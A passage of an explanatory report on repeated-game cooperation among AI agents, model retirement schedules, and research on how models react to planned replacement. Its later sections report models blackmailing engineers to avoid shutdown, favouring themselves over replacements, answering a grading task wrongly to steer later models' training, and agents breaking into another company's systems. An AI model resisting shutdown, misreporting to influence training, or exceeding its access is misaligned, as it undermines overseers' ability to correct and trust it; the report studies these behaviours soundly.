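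The difference is in the direction theory predicts. The threat to stop contributing is enough to sustain full contributions when the game has an 80 percent chance of continuing, but not when players know the tenth round is the last. But when Teo added the sentence "This is the final round," the model kept contributing about as much as before at four of the five settings for the randomness of its answers. Teo concludes that the model had learned to associate open-ended games with cooperation and wasn't reasoning from its position in the game.

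That conclusion depends on a flawed prompt. In the version that Teo prints, the game has ten rounds, but the model sees the results of only rounds one and two and then immediately reads that this is the final round. A model could reasonably think the current round is round three. Contributing in the last round would be better evidence if the history contained all nine earlier rounds.

Teo suggests that models larger than Qwen 32B may be able to reason backward, and points to the last-round defection in Affonso's data. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 are among the leading models in that comparison and usually cooperated in round ten.

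Another question is whether models, like people, learn to defect earlier as they gain experience. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of five copies of the same model. In each of many episodes, every pair played a prisoner's dilemma of "exactly" ten rounds. The agents also received anonymous records of the moves in earlier episodes, so they could learn how games tended to end without recognizing a partner. The study used five small models, with 7 to 12 billion weights each, and three of them were *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

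If cooperation unraveled as it does among experienced people, the first defection would come late in the first episodes and earlier in later ones. Jung and colleagues found no clear shift like this. The agents often switched back and forth or defected at random in an early round, so the round of the first defection was a poor indicator of how they played the endgame. Human beginners also play erratically, but with practice most learn to cooperate until a certain round and then defect. The models were not trained between episodes and only had a longer text to read.

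Jung and colleagues then instructed two of the five agents to keep cooperating and not to exploit the final rounds. Among the reasoning models, the other three agents cooperated about 9 percentage points more often and first defected 0.6 rounds later. Among the two models without a reasoning step, the other three cooperated about 10 points less often and first defected 1.4 rounds earlier. The result for the reasoning models matches Mao and colleagues' finding that steady cooperators helped to sustain cooperation among people.

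Qwen3-8B's written reasoning explains some of its early defections. In round three of a 30-round match, it let *p* be the chance that its opponent would cooperate. It calculated that cooperating would earn 3*p* and defecting 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 4*p* + 1, and it defected because 4*p* + 1 is always larger. This calculation is correct for the last round, but in round three it leaves out how defecting affects the opponent's choices in the remaining 27 rounds.

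Jung and colleagues then added one sentence to the prompt, reminding the models that the move with the highest immediate payoff may not lead to the highest total. With this reminder, Qwen3-8B cooperated more and defected later in the ten-round games. In 30-round matches against scripted opponents, it also distinguished better between generous and exploitative partners, and the gap between its cooperation rates with the two rose from 53 to 80 percentage points. The reminder had little effect on Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning step.

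### How much depends on the prompt

Llama 3.3 70B behaved very differently in two of these studies. In Pal and colleagues' study, it always cooperated in the first round and after mutual cooperation. In Affonso's, it cooperated in only 19.9 percent of rounds, and less often after an opponent had cooperated (14.3 percent) than after a defection (22.2 percent). Affonso's figures include other games and come from a setting that makes answers more random, but these differences seem too small to explain such a large gap. The wording of the prompts may explain part of it.

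Adding one sentence to the prompt can reverse a model's play. In their basic prompt, Pal and colleagues told the models that their final reward was the total number of points, but didn't ask them to maximize it. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o cooperated under this prompt but defected almost always when the researchers added "Maximize your own number of points". When the researchers instead added "Be a saint", four of the five models cooperated whatever their partner had done. According to Pal and colleagues, Trung-Kiet Huynh and colleagues (2025) told models that they would play exactly ten rounds and found that the models' strategies depended strongly on whether the prompt was in English or Vietnamese.

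An experiment on known endings must also establish that the model knows which round it is playing. Affonso's prompt gives the number of the current round. The prompt in Jung and colleagues' study states the length of the game and lists the past moves, so the model has to count them to know that it has reached the tenth and last round. If it cooperates in that round, it may have lost count. If a prompt leaves out the length of the game, researchers can't interpret cooperation in the last round as a failure of backward induction, because the model didn't know which round was the last.

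### Disposition, missing steps or recall

A model that cooperates in a known last round may care about something besides its own points. Affonso favors this interpretation for the Claude models, whose written explanations mention fairness and mutual benefit two to three times as often as those of other developers' models. The interpretation gets some support from Claude Sonnet 4, which defected when the prompt told it to "Maximize your own number of points". Its cooperation in the tenth round therefore need not come from an inability to see that defecting would earn it more points.

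But that experiment is also evidence that the models that switched to constant defection were not reasoning carefully at all. The game had no announced end, and in such a game a player that always defects usually earns less than one that cooperates with a cooperative partner. Those models seem to have responded to the competitive tone of the sentence. When told to maximize its points, GPT-5 kept cooperating after mutual cooperation, and it was also the only model to defect in a known last round. Of the five models, its play is the easiest to explain as an attempt to earn points.

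Second, models may not reason backward from the last round. Defecting in round ten doesn't require such reasoning, so a model that cooperates there has either overlooked the ending or chosen not to exploit it. Defecting in round nine requires one step of backward reasoning, but it benefits the model only if its partner is likely to defect in round ten anyway. None of these studies told the models what to expect from their partners, so cooperation in round nine doesn't show that a model failed to reason backward.

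Defection in round one is just as hard to interpret. GPT-5 Nano might have reasoned backward from round ten, or it might have treated each round as the only one, as Qwen3-8B did in its written calculation. GPT-5 Nano used "equilibrium" in its explanations three times as often as Claude Opus 4.6 did, but this doesn't establish which kind of reasoning it used. Affonso's comparison doesn't include a game with a high continuation probability, which would help to distinguish the two. In that game, a model that defects because of the known ending would have a reason to cooperate, while one that ignores the future would keep defecting.

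The third possibility is that models recall what people have written about these games. The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 appears in many textbooks, and replacing "cooperate" with the letter J hardly disguises it. A model might then cooperate because tit-for-tat is famous, or defect in round ten because textbooks recommend it. Changing the payoffs gives some idea of how much a model relies on such associations. Pal and colleagues tried a game in which each player earned 10 points for mutual cooperation, 9 for mutual defection, and 19 for defecting on a cooperator. A player gains 9 points by cheating a grim-trigger partner and loses only 1 in each later round, so cooperation is worthwhile only if at least nine more rounds are likely. The prompt described the game's length only as "several rounds". Claude Sonnet 4 still used Forgiver, as it did when cheating gained it only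 1 point. GPT-5 came close to always defecting.

Claude Sonnet 4's cooperation thus looks more like a fixed habit than a judgment about the particular game. The habit may come from its training to be considerate or from the literature, but its origin matters less to a trading partner than how easily it breaks, and a single sentence in the deployer's instructions was enough to end it.

Training can also change such habits. According to Pal and colleagues, Elizaveta Tennant and colleagues used *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward, to train a small language model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They rewarded it for following moral rules or for raising both players' combined payoff, and concluded that this was a promising way to replace selfish strategies. By contrast, a model rewarded only for its own points in games of fixed length would earn more by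 defecting in the last round, whatever its partner did, so theory suggests that training would strengthen that move first. Whether defection then spread to the round before would depend on how the model's training partners played the last round.

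## What published retirement schedules do to the horizon

In most of these experiments, researchers told the models how long the game would last. A working agent would most likely learn its end date from the retirement schedule of the company that runs its model. Some schedules give a definite last day from the start, while others give only the earliest date the model could be retired.

### Floors, notices and fixed dates

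Anthropic sets an earliest retirement date for each active model. For a model released on June 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives the retirement date as "not sooner than June 9, 2027". Under the policy in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, customers later get at least 60 days' notice of the actual date. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic gave 61 days' notice that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30. Its four previous notices, going back to December 2025, gave 60 to 62 days. Before that, customers sometimes got much longer notice, up to 189 days for Claude Opus 3.

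OpenAI publishes no such floor but promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and at least three for image generators and specialized variants, such as its Codex models for programming. Preview models may get as little as two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. OpenAI also provides the shutdown date in machine-readable form, so an agent with access to that service could look up its own model's shutdown date.

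OpenAI gave six months' notice of GPT-5's retirement, from June 11 to December 11, 2026, but only three months' notice for GPT-4o. On October 14, 2026, it announced that it would shut down the two remaining versions of GPT-4o on January 14, 2027, along with GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. The six-month minimum should apply to all of these, because none is a preview model or an image generator, and none resembles OpenAI's examples of specialized variants. OpenAI's schedule includes no safety or compliance reason for the shorter notice. So despite the policy, a customer who had seen no notice by early October couldn't count on another six months.

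Google's *Gemini deprecations*, last updated in June 2026, lists either no shutdown date or the earliest possible one. Google promises to announce the exact date in advance but doesn't commit to a minimum notice period. On Google Cloud, its platform for business customers, Google announces a model's retirement date once the next stable version is out. Under an older version of the policy, *Model versions and lifecycle*, a stable model typically had a retirement date from its release.

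Microsoft, which rents out models from many developers through its Foundry service, used to give OpenAI's models a "not sooner than" retirement date, typically one year out. It now fixes the retirement date of a generally available model at launch, usually 18 months ahead, and grants no extensions. Customers get a reminder at least 60 days before that date. Microsoft can still retire a model early over security or compliance problems. Preview models keep a "not sooner than" date, typically 90 days out.

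### What a notice changes

Two agents can learn from a "not sooner than" retirement date that they have at least until then. Backward induction needs a last round, or at least a latest possible one, so it can't start from this minimum, but it can start from a notice that gives the retirement date.

Suppose the two purchasing agents now trade every day, run on the same model, and both read any notice on the day it appears. Let *p* be the chance, on any day before the notice, that the next day also begins without one. Let *N* be the number of dealings in the notice period. Once the notice is out, the last day is common knowledge, so both agents defect in all *N* dealings, whatever they did before. Each agent therefore earns *N* points during the notice period.

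If both play grim trigger until the notice, an agent that cooperates expects

3/(1 − *p*) + *N*.

An agent that defects today expects

5 + *p*/(1 − *p*) + *N*.

*N* appears in both totals and cancels out, so cooperation before the notice requires *p* to be at least 1/2, the same threshold as in a game that stops at random. The agents know that they will cheat each other throughout the notice period, but this doesn't unravel their earlier cooperation, because they never know in advance when the notice period will start.

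The threshold is easy to meet when agents trade often. If they trade daily and expect the notice in 30 days on average, the chance *p* of reaching the next trade without one is about 97 percent. If they trade weekly and expect the notice in four weeks on average, *p* is still 75 percent.

Suppose two selfish agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had dealt with each other once a day from September 29, 2025, the date in the model's identifier. They would have had 366 dealings before the retirement notice and 61 after it. If both had cooperated until the notice and then defected, each would have earned 1,159 points. Steady cooperation would have earned each of them 1,281, so defecting after the notice would have lost each about 9.5 percent.

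However, the notice must not be so predictable that the agents know the latest day it could arrive, because they could then reason backward from that day instead. Anthropic's earliest retirement dates, or floors, give some indication of when to expect a notice. Going by the floors in an earlier version of Anthropic's list, the notice for Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came 30 days before their floor of May 14, 2026, the notice for Opus 4.1 came 61 days before its floor of August 5, and the notice for Sonnet 4.5 came one day after its floor of September 29. Three notices are too few to establish a rule, and Anthropic promises no latest date. The calculation holds as long as the agents think they could get past the usual window without a notice and would then expect at least one more day without one.

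A deprecation without a retirement date leaves the horizon indefinite. Anthropic deprecated one model on June 9, 2026 and still lists its retirement date as "to be announced". Google deprecated an image generator on October 6 without announcing a shutdown date. Users of these models know that the end is closer, but they have no known last round from which to start backward induction.

### How much of the notice period is at risk

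If each agent thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the other will cooperate until cheated, the bound from the section on cooperative types implies that cooperation is at risk in at most the last 24 dealings. With 60 days' notice, two agents that deal once a day and have cooperated so far will therefore keep cooperating for at least the first 36 days of the notice period.

The table applies the same bound to other notice periods, assuming a model that serves for 540 days and has one dealing a day. The numbers are an illustration, not a forecast, because nobody has measured what real agents believe about each other.

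| When the agents learn the last day | Dealings lost if both are certainly selfish | At risk with a 10% chance of a cooperative type | At risk with a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 weeks before | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 60 days before | 60 | 24 | 60 |
| 6 months before | 180 | 24 | 180 |
| At launch | 540 | 24 | 249 |

If both agents are certainly selfish, a date fixed at launch, like Microsoft's, would prevent cooperation from the first day, while two weeks' notice would put only 14 dealings at risk. If there is a 10 percent chance that an agent is a cooperative type, a fixed date does no more harm than 60 days' notice. Giving customers six months instead of two to test a replacement then puts no additional dealings at risk.

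This doubt also strengthens cooperation before the notice. An agent that cheats early reveals that it is selfish, so it loses about 2 points on each of the 36 days when it could otherwise have counted on cooperation. That loss alone is much larger than the 2 points it gains by cheating once, so cooperation before the notice no longer depends on *p*.

The number of dealings left matters, and it can be small even when the notice period is long. Agents that trade on Mondays had eight dealings left between the notice of Sonnet 4.5's retirement and the retirement itself. All eight fall within the last 24 dealings, so a 10 percent chance of a cooperative type does not guarantee cooperation in any of them.

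### Why the date may not be the end

The same model can retire on different dates on different platforms. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, but in June Microsoft listed its Foundry retirement date as February 6, 2027, eight weeks later. Microsoft listed October 1, 2026 for GPT-4o, fifteen weeks before OpenAI's date. Anthropic lets Amazon and Google set the dates on Bedrock and Google Cloud. It says Microsoft Foundry follows Anthropic's dates, but Microsoft's June schedule listed October 19 for Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic retired on August 5.

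A model's retirement date can differ between platforms, which can confuse even customers. In a Google developer forum post titled *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a user asked why the model had no shutdown date on one of Google's services but a retirement date of October 20, 2026 on another. An agent's trading partner usually knows less than a customer. It may know the agent's model but not its platform, in which case each side has private information about when the trade will end. Cooperation can then survive even if each side knows its own date, as the section on uncertain endings explained.

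Some customers can keep using a model after its official retirement date. OpenAI sometimes sells them dedicated capacity to do so. On Foundry, fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o can run until October 1, 2027, a year after the standard version retires.

Companies also move their dates. A user posted an email from OpenAI on its forum, under the title *Deprecation notice*, that gave July 23, 2026 as the last day of a speech model. OpenAI's schedule now gives January 6, 2027. According to a list in the same discussion, another model was still working four days after its shutdown date. Microsoft has changed the dates of preview models despite its rule against extensions. In *Azure OpenAI is prematurely cutting off support for Sora 2 too early*, a customer complained that the video generator would end on June 6, 2026. Microsoft later scheduled one version to end on July 15 and the other on September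 15.

The possibility of a postponement can be enough to sustain cooperation through the whole notice period. Let *x* be the chance that the company postpones the announced date, and let *L* be the number of additional dealings the agents would then expect before a new notice. On the announced last day, an agent gains 2 points by defecting. If the trade continues, it loses 2 points in each of the additional dealings. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if

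*x* × *L* ≥ 1.

A 2 percent chance of 50 more dealings would meet this condition. Cooperation is then worthwhile earlier in the notice period too, because even more dealings remain. However, the postponement has to leave the new end date open. If the company replaced one final date with another, selfish agents would defect throughout the extension, so the prospect of an extension would give them no reason to cooperate beforehand.

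In 2026, Google postponed the retirement of its Gemini 2.5 models on the Gemini API without setting a new date. In April, according to Google's *Vertex AI release notes*, the company had changed the models' retirement dates on Google Cloud, its other service, to October 16. The Gemini API schedule also gave October 16 as the earliest possible date. On September 18, Google announced that it would keep serving the models through the Gemini API "until further notice". It gave that notice on November 2, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, and the retirement took effect on December 1. Agents that had expected to stop on October 16 therefore had 17 more days with no known end date, then 29 days in which they could know the date.

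Google planned to send Gemini 2.5 Pro requests to a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, after December 1 rather than reject them. It made a similar switch with Gemini 3.7 Flash, but without advance notice in its release notes. It released that model on August 13, 2026, and on October 8 it announced the deprecation and began sending requests to the successor. Google Cloud still listed the old model as supported on November 16, according to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. A switch without notice leaves no time for endgame defection, but it also makes the partner's tests of the old model out of date.

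### Whose horizon it is

So far, each agent has cared only about the points it earns up to the retirement date. Few real agents are likely to have exactly that horizon.

A deployer might start a new instance every morning, give it the trading record and end it once it has placed the day's order. If each instance cares only about its own trade, it plays a one-round game and defects, however far off the model's retirement date is. If an instance instead handles ten exchanges in one afternoon and knows there will be ten, the tenth is its last round, even if the model stays in service for another year.

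The deployer's horizon is usually much longer than the model's, because the deployer can switch to another model and keep the same suppliers. Model providers encourage customers to switch early. Anthropic advises them to move to the recommended replacement as soon as possible, so many agents will make their last deals well before the retirement date, on a day only the deployer knows. On Foundry, Microsoft automatically upgrades many deployments to a successor unless the customer has turned this off.

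The table compares these horizons with that of the developer, which will want to sell the next model too:

| What the agent tries to maximize | What ends its horizon | What the retirement date does |
|---|---|---|
| The result of one instance | The end of the conversation or run, perhaps within minutes | Nothing, unless the instance is still running that day |
| The model's total result while in service | Retirement | Creates a known last round |
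| The deployer's profit | The end of the business relationship | Little, if the partner holds the successor responsible |
| The developer's income | The end of the product line | Little, if customers judge the next model by the last one |

(A model might also care about something after its retirement, such as the preservation of its weights, which Anthropic has promised.)

A retirement date can cause defection only if several conditions hold. The agent's goal must cover many dealings and stop at retirement, for example because the deployer told it to maximize savings up to that date or plans to end the trade instead of replacing the model. The deployer must also keep the agent working until close to the retirement date, and the agent must know the date. These conditions are enough for defection in the last dealing. For defection to spread to earlier dealings, the partner must also know the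 date, and each side must expect the other to act on it.

An agent is unlikely to learn its exact retirement date from training. Anthropic trained Claude Fable 5 on data up to January 2026 and released it in June, so the training data can't contain a retirement notice that Anthropic writes after the release. The agent would have to find the date in its instructions, on the web or in a machine-readable field like OpenAI's. It might guess an approximate date if its training data included older schedules, but a guess is much weaker than the common knowledge that backward induction requires. A deployer worried about endgame defection can leave the date out of the instructions, although this won't help if the agent can look it up.

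### Pricing agents and collusion

Unraveling helps customers when it ends collusion, as with the two sales agents from the section on games with several equilibria. If both charge $2.00 for a product that costs them $1.00, they split 100 customers a day and each earns $50. An agent that charges slightly less than the other can earn almost $100 for one day, but after that both sell at cost and earn nothing.

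An agent that undercuts therefore gains almost $50 once and loses $50 on each later day that the agents would have kept the price high. These amounts are nearly equal, so collusion before the notice requires a *p* of about 1/2, as cooperation does for the purchasing agents. After the notice, if prices can be any fraction of a cent, the agents compete the price down to $1.00, and customers save $100 a day. That comes to $6,000 with 60 days' notice, and would come to $18,300 with the 183 days that OpenAI gave for GPT-5. If the last day were known from launch, the agents could never sustain the high price.

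Doubt about the other seller protects collusion just as it protects honest trade. Suppose each agent thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the other will charge $2.00 until someone undercuts it. With *n* days left, an agent that undercuts now earns at most $100 in total. If it waits until the other undercuts, it earns $50 a day from a partner of the stubborn type and at worst nothing from a selfish one, for an average of at least

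0.1 × 50*n* = 5*n* dollars.

Waiting is certainly better if *n* is more than 20. If the agents were colluding when the notice came, customers can then expect lower prices on at most the last 20 days, saving at most $2,000.

The firms behind pricing agents will still be in the market after the models retire. If each agent maximizes its firm's profit over many years, and the successors can see how the old models set prices, the retirement date doesn't end collusion between sellers. An early, fixed date that both sellers know undermines collusion most, but it also does the most harm to honest purchasing agents. A developer that publishes one schedule for all its customers therefore can't protect honest trade and discourage price-fixing at the same time.

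## What models do when told they will be replaced

A model has a reason to act differently as its retirement approaches only if it believes it knows when that will be, cares about something beyond its present task, and can gain by acting before the date. Researchers have some evidence on each condition, but it comes mostly from tests in which a model learns that people plan to replace it and can try to prevent it. By contrast, a purchasing agent that sends rejects on the last Monday can take advantage of a partner that will have no chance to retaliate, but it can't delay its retirement by doing so.

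### Knowing and believing the date

A model usually has to learn its retirement date from a prompt or a web page. The test prompts in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) include a formal notice of decommissioning on "Friday at 17:00", a remark that the service will close at the end of the month, and a message that leaves the model about ten minutes. Of the 80 prompts, 14 announce a permanent shutdown and 8 a temporary one. Comparing a model's answers to these two groups could show whether it reacts to the date or to the permanence of the shutdown. But each prompt is a single message, with no partner for the model to cooperate with or cheat.

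A model may also suspect that the news is invented. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) simulated an AI laboratory about to run an experiment that the model had objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the situation might be a test in 12 of 20 runs. Models from other developers did so in at most 2 of 20. If a model thinks a retirement notice is part of a test, its reaction is poor evidence of how it would react to a real one.

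Even without notice, a model could expect to be retired fairly soon. According to *Future agents shouldn’t care about being undeployed for misbehavior*, an August 2026 LessWrong post, the median OpenAI or Anthropic model has stayed in service for about a year and a half, and recent ones for less. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* reports that OpenAI generally retires models that are two generations old, and that it chose December 23, 2026 as GPT-5.6's last day in ChatGPT. A model that knew the two-generation rule could predict what would lead to its retirement, but not the date.

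### Tests in which a model learns of its replacement

Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in fictional scenarios in which people planned to take it offline and replace it. According to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the model argued for its continued existence, especially if the successor didn't share its values. It would have gone offline whichever successor replaced it, so this difference suggests that its behavior also depended on the successor's values. The model strongly preferred ethical means, but when the scenario offered none, it sometimes turned to harmful ones.

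In a 2025 study, Anthropic tested models from several developers in similar dilemmas to study *agentic misalignment*, which means harmful actions that an AI agent takes on its own initiative, against the wishes of the people it works for. In the simulations, some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The study did not show that they had weighed their remaining time in service.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests instead that Claude took the prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way AI characters often act in fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Further training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misconduct, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. If this explanation is right, the results reveal little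 about incentives, because a model acting out a story might not respond to how many days it has left or how much it could gain.

Training has since reduced such misbehavior. In one of Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of runs, averaged over three tests. Training it on examples of an AI that simply resisted similar temptations reduced this to 15 percent. When the examples also included ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 percent. According to the Jerusalem Post, Anthropic says its models, beginning with Claude Haiku 4.5, no longer resort to blackmail in testing.

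A more controlled test asks a model the same question in two roles. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models the test scores of two AI systems, one already in use and the other a candidate to replace it. The candidate's average score was higher, by up to 5 percentage points. Each model judged 1,000 such cases twice, once as the system in use and once as the candidate. A reasonable judge might keep the old system when the gap is small, because switching has downsides, but its answer shouldn't depend on its role. Migliarini and colleagues counted how often a model chose itself in both roles.

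Thirteen of the 23 models did so in more than 40 percent of cases. The rate was 61 percent for GPT-5.2, 20 percent for GPT-5.1 and 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model might choose itself only because it argues for whatever role it has. This is less likely for the candidate role, where the models mostly agreed with a neutral judge. The most biased models disagreed with the judge when they were the system in use. They also invented switching costs that the prompt hadn't mentioned.

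The two Claude models in this comparison, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, had the lowest rates. They are also the only two released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling its own misconduct tests, some of which involved avoiding a shutdown. Their low rates may partly reflect that training. When Migliarini and colleagues used the models' real names and scores, Sonnet 4.5 accepted nearly every proposed replacement, including some with lower scores, so a low rate can come from deference as well as good judgment.

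The description of the successor also made a difference. Without a description, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B chose itself in both roles in 77 percent of cases. This fell to 68 percent when the prompt described the candidate as the old model with some further training, and rose to 81 percent when the prompt mentioned a competitor. Results for a version that reasons before answering moved in the same direction, but they varied so much between runs that the changes may be chance. When the prompt used the models' real names, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted Gemini 3 Pro as its replacement in 89 percent of trials, but accepted Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 27 percent. A model that regards its successor as a continuation of itself could still plan beyond its own retirement. However, the experiment involved only a one-time choice and did not test how a model would treat a trading partner.

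An experiment on grading gives better evidence that models can care about something beyond their present task. Lynch and colleagues showed models records of another AI refusing an instruction on ethical grounds and asked whether that AI had complied. The correct answer was always no. In one version, the prompt said that developers would use a "no" to train later models not to refuse. In the other, it said they would use a "yes" to do this. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong answer in 74 percent of cases in the first version and 3 percent in the second. The records were the same in both, so its answers depended on what it expected to happen to later models.

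Other developers' models gave the wrong answer in at most about 14 percent of cases in the first version. But Lynch and colleagues had chosen records about causes that Claude models often defend, so the comparison doesn't show that the other models care only about the task. Most Claude models usually declined when the prompt allowed it, although some still gave wrong answers.

The table separates reasons to resist retirement from reasons to cheat a trading partner, because a model can have either without the other.

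| What the model cares about | Reason to resist retirement | Reason to cheat on the last Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing its present task | Only if retirement would interrupt it | Only if cheating helps with the task |
| Its own points while in service | Yes, to earn more | Yes |
| How later models or the world turn out | Yes, if its successor would work against this | Only if cheating serves these aims |
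| The deployer's savings up to the retirement date | None, if it doesn't count savings after that date | Yes |
| Treating partners fairly | None | None |

### Separating the date from everything else

No study appears to have varied a model's retirement date while the model played a repeated game. In the replacement tests, the model typically learns that it will be replaced, faces a threat to its goals, and has an opportunity to prevent the replacement. If it misbehaves, it might be reacting to any of these. It usually faces a single situation, with no partner that could later reward it for cooperating. It also treats its replacement as something it may be able to prevent, whereas backward induction assumes that the players take the end of the game as given.

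The matrix games from the section on language models have the opposite limitation. Their prompts specify the last round but don't describe it as the model's retirement.

Suppose researchers had a purchasing agent trade for 20 rounds with a scripted partner that plays grim trigger. In the first version, the prompt includes no mention of the trade ending or the model retiring. In the second, the model is told that the trade ends after round 20 but that it will stay in service. In the third, it is told that it will retire after round 20 and its successor will take over the trade. If the model cooperates less in round 20 only when the trade ends, it is reacting to the end of the business relationship. If it also cooperates less when a successor will take over, it seems to consider only what happens during its own service.

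Such an experiment would need nearly 400 games per version to detect a fall from 50 to 40 percent cooperation in the last round by the usual statistical standards. Lynch and colleagues ran each of their laboratory and business scenarios 20 times per model, which they considered enough to tell whether a behavior recurs but not to rank models by how often it does.

### Anthropic's promises to retiring models

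On November 4, 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all models it releases or uses heavily internally for at least as long as the company exists. One reason it gave was that models had misbehaved in tests where they faced replacement. It also promised to interview models when it deprecates them and to record their preferences about how future models are developed and used, though it did not commit to acting on those preferences. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement. It asked for a standard interview procedure and more help for users who valued a particular model. Anthropic then developed the procedure and published advice for those users.

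Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the model remained available to paying users of the company's chat service and, on request, to developers. In its interviews, Opus 3 described itself as "at peace" with its retirement and asked for a way to keep sharing its reflections. Anthropic gave it a newsletter and planned to publish its essays weekly for at least three months, with staff reviewing but not editing them. The company has not promised other models the same treatment.

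These promises affect a model's incentives if it values being used again. Let *V* be the value to the model of staying in service, and let *q* be the chance that it gets the same value after retirement because somebody runs it again. Suppose the model could try to prevent its retirement and would succeed with probability *s*. If it doesn't try, it expects *qV*. If it tries, it expects

*sV* + (1 − *s*)*qV*,

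which is better by *s*(1 − *q*)*V*. Preserving the weights makes it possible for *q* to be above zero, so it weakens the motive to resist. At *q* = 1/2, the motive is half as strong as it would be if the developer deleted the weights. But some motive remains as long as *q* is below 1, because the model keeps its chance of later use even if it tries to resist and fails.

If nobody would run the model again after a failed attempt, trying would be worth only *sV*, and the model would do better to accept retirement whenever *q* is greater than *s*. A developer could adopt this rule while keeping all weights, by bringing back only models with a good record.

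The exception for Opus 3 has a little of this effect. Anthropic chose the model partly for its character and its popularity with users, and described it as its most aligned model at the time of release. A later model might infer that a good record improves its own chances of continued access. Suppose a clean record raises those chances by 5 percentage points and the developer learns of half of all cheating. Cheating then lowers the expected value of continued access by 2.5 percent of *V*, so this deters a model only if *V* is more than 40 times the gain from cheating.

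Continued access can also prolong a trading relationship. Under the condition for postponed dates in the section on retirement schedules, cooperation is worthwhile on the announced last day if there is a 5 percent chance of an open-ended extension in which the agents would expect at least 20 more dealings. Such an extension requires the deployer to obtain access and keep trading with the same partner. Preserved weights alone do not extend the relationship, because a partner can't reward or punish a model that nobody is running.

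For the promises to affect a model's behavior, they must also appear in its training data or context. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out before Anthropic made them, so they could reach it only through a prompt or the web. Claude Fable 5's training data is more recent and could include them.

### Whether retirement is a hostile move

In *On Deprecations* (2025, revised April 2026), Tessera and Janus of Anima Labs, a group that studies language models, argue that developers should stop retiring models while so much about them remains uncertain. They regard the relationship between people and AI as a repeated game in which a developer retires old models and then deals with new ones. Later models learn how the developer treated earlier ones, because their training data includes public reports and text that earlier models wrote. In this game, retiring a model without regard for its interests is a hostile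 move, and later models may respond by cooperating less. The argument doesn't depend on whether models are conscious, since a system without feelings can still pursue goals and respond to how others treat it.

In this account, the developer resembles the chain store, whose conduct toward one competitor influences what the next one expects. A developer that breaks its promises to one model will find it harder to make a credible offer to another. But unlike a punishment, a retirement date that stays the same however the model behaves changes the model's payoff from every choice by the same amount, so it gives the model no reason to treat the developer better or worse. The reputation argument therefore holds only if later models treat the retirement of earlier ones as evidence about the developer's intentions and change their own behavior because of it. Researchers have not examined this in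 the replacement tests or the repeated games.

Tessera and Janus also expect rapid turnover to favor models with short horizons, which focus on quick exploitation instead of lasting cooperation. They compare this with species that produce many short-lived offspring. Their argument is weakest in explaining how length of service would affect training. By their own description, a model's reward usually depends on a single message or conversation, which is the same length whether the model later serves for one year or ten. They reply that a model's expectations about how people will react also influence what it learns. Length of service could therefore matter, but they don't measure how much.

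Tessera and Janus cite 630 interviews with 14 Claude models, conducted by three AI interviewers with different attitudes, as evidence that models object to retirement. Aversion to ending appeared in every generation they studied, but the answers about deprecation were also the ones that depended most on the interviewer. Claude Sonnet 3.6, which was neutral in Anthropic's trial interview, reacted most strongly to deprecation. Tessera and Janus suspect that Anthropic's interview concealed the model's real attitude, but their own interviews may have produced the stronger reaction. To find out how much a model minds, researchers would need to see what it gives up to avoid retirement as well as what it tells an interviewer.

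They object that Anthropic has promised to keep a model's weights, which makes its return possible, but hasn't promised to bring it back. By the time a model returns, its working relationships may have ended and other models may have taken over its work. In the formula above, *q* may be close to zero, and even a model that returns may get less than *V*.

Anthropic retires models mainly because of cost, which it says rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. Tessera and Janus propose that developers retire a model only when demand falls below a sustainable level, or hand it over to a foundation. Under a demand-based rule, unlike a fixed date, a model's length of service would depend partly on its conduct. But the deployer pays for the model, and its trading partners don't. If a purchasing agent saved its deployer money by cheating suppliers, demand for it might rise and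 keep it in service longer.

### Early withdrawal as a punishment

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI stopped running one of the models involved, and some people worried about what future agents would learn from this. They recalled a parable about soldiers who are already late and have nothing to lose by rebelling, because lateness and treason are both punished by death. An agent that has misbehaved slightly might likewise conclude that it should do as much as it can before anyone stops it.

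*Future agents shouldn't care about being undeployed for misbehavior* replies that early withdrawal changes little, because developers soon retire nearly all of their models anyway. If a model cares about the state of the world, most of what it values lies far in the future. It would therefore gain much more from a future in which people avoid building a hostile superintelligence and still have its weights than from a few more months of service. OpenAI kept the withdrawn model's weights, so that model could still benefit from such a future.

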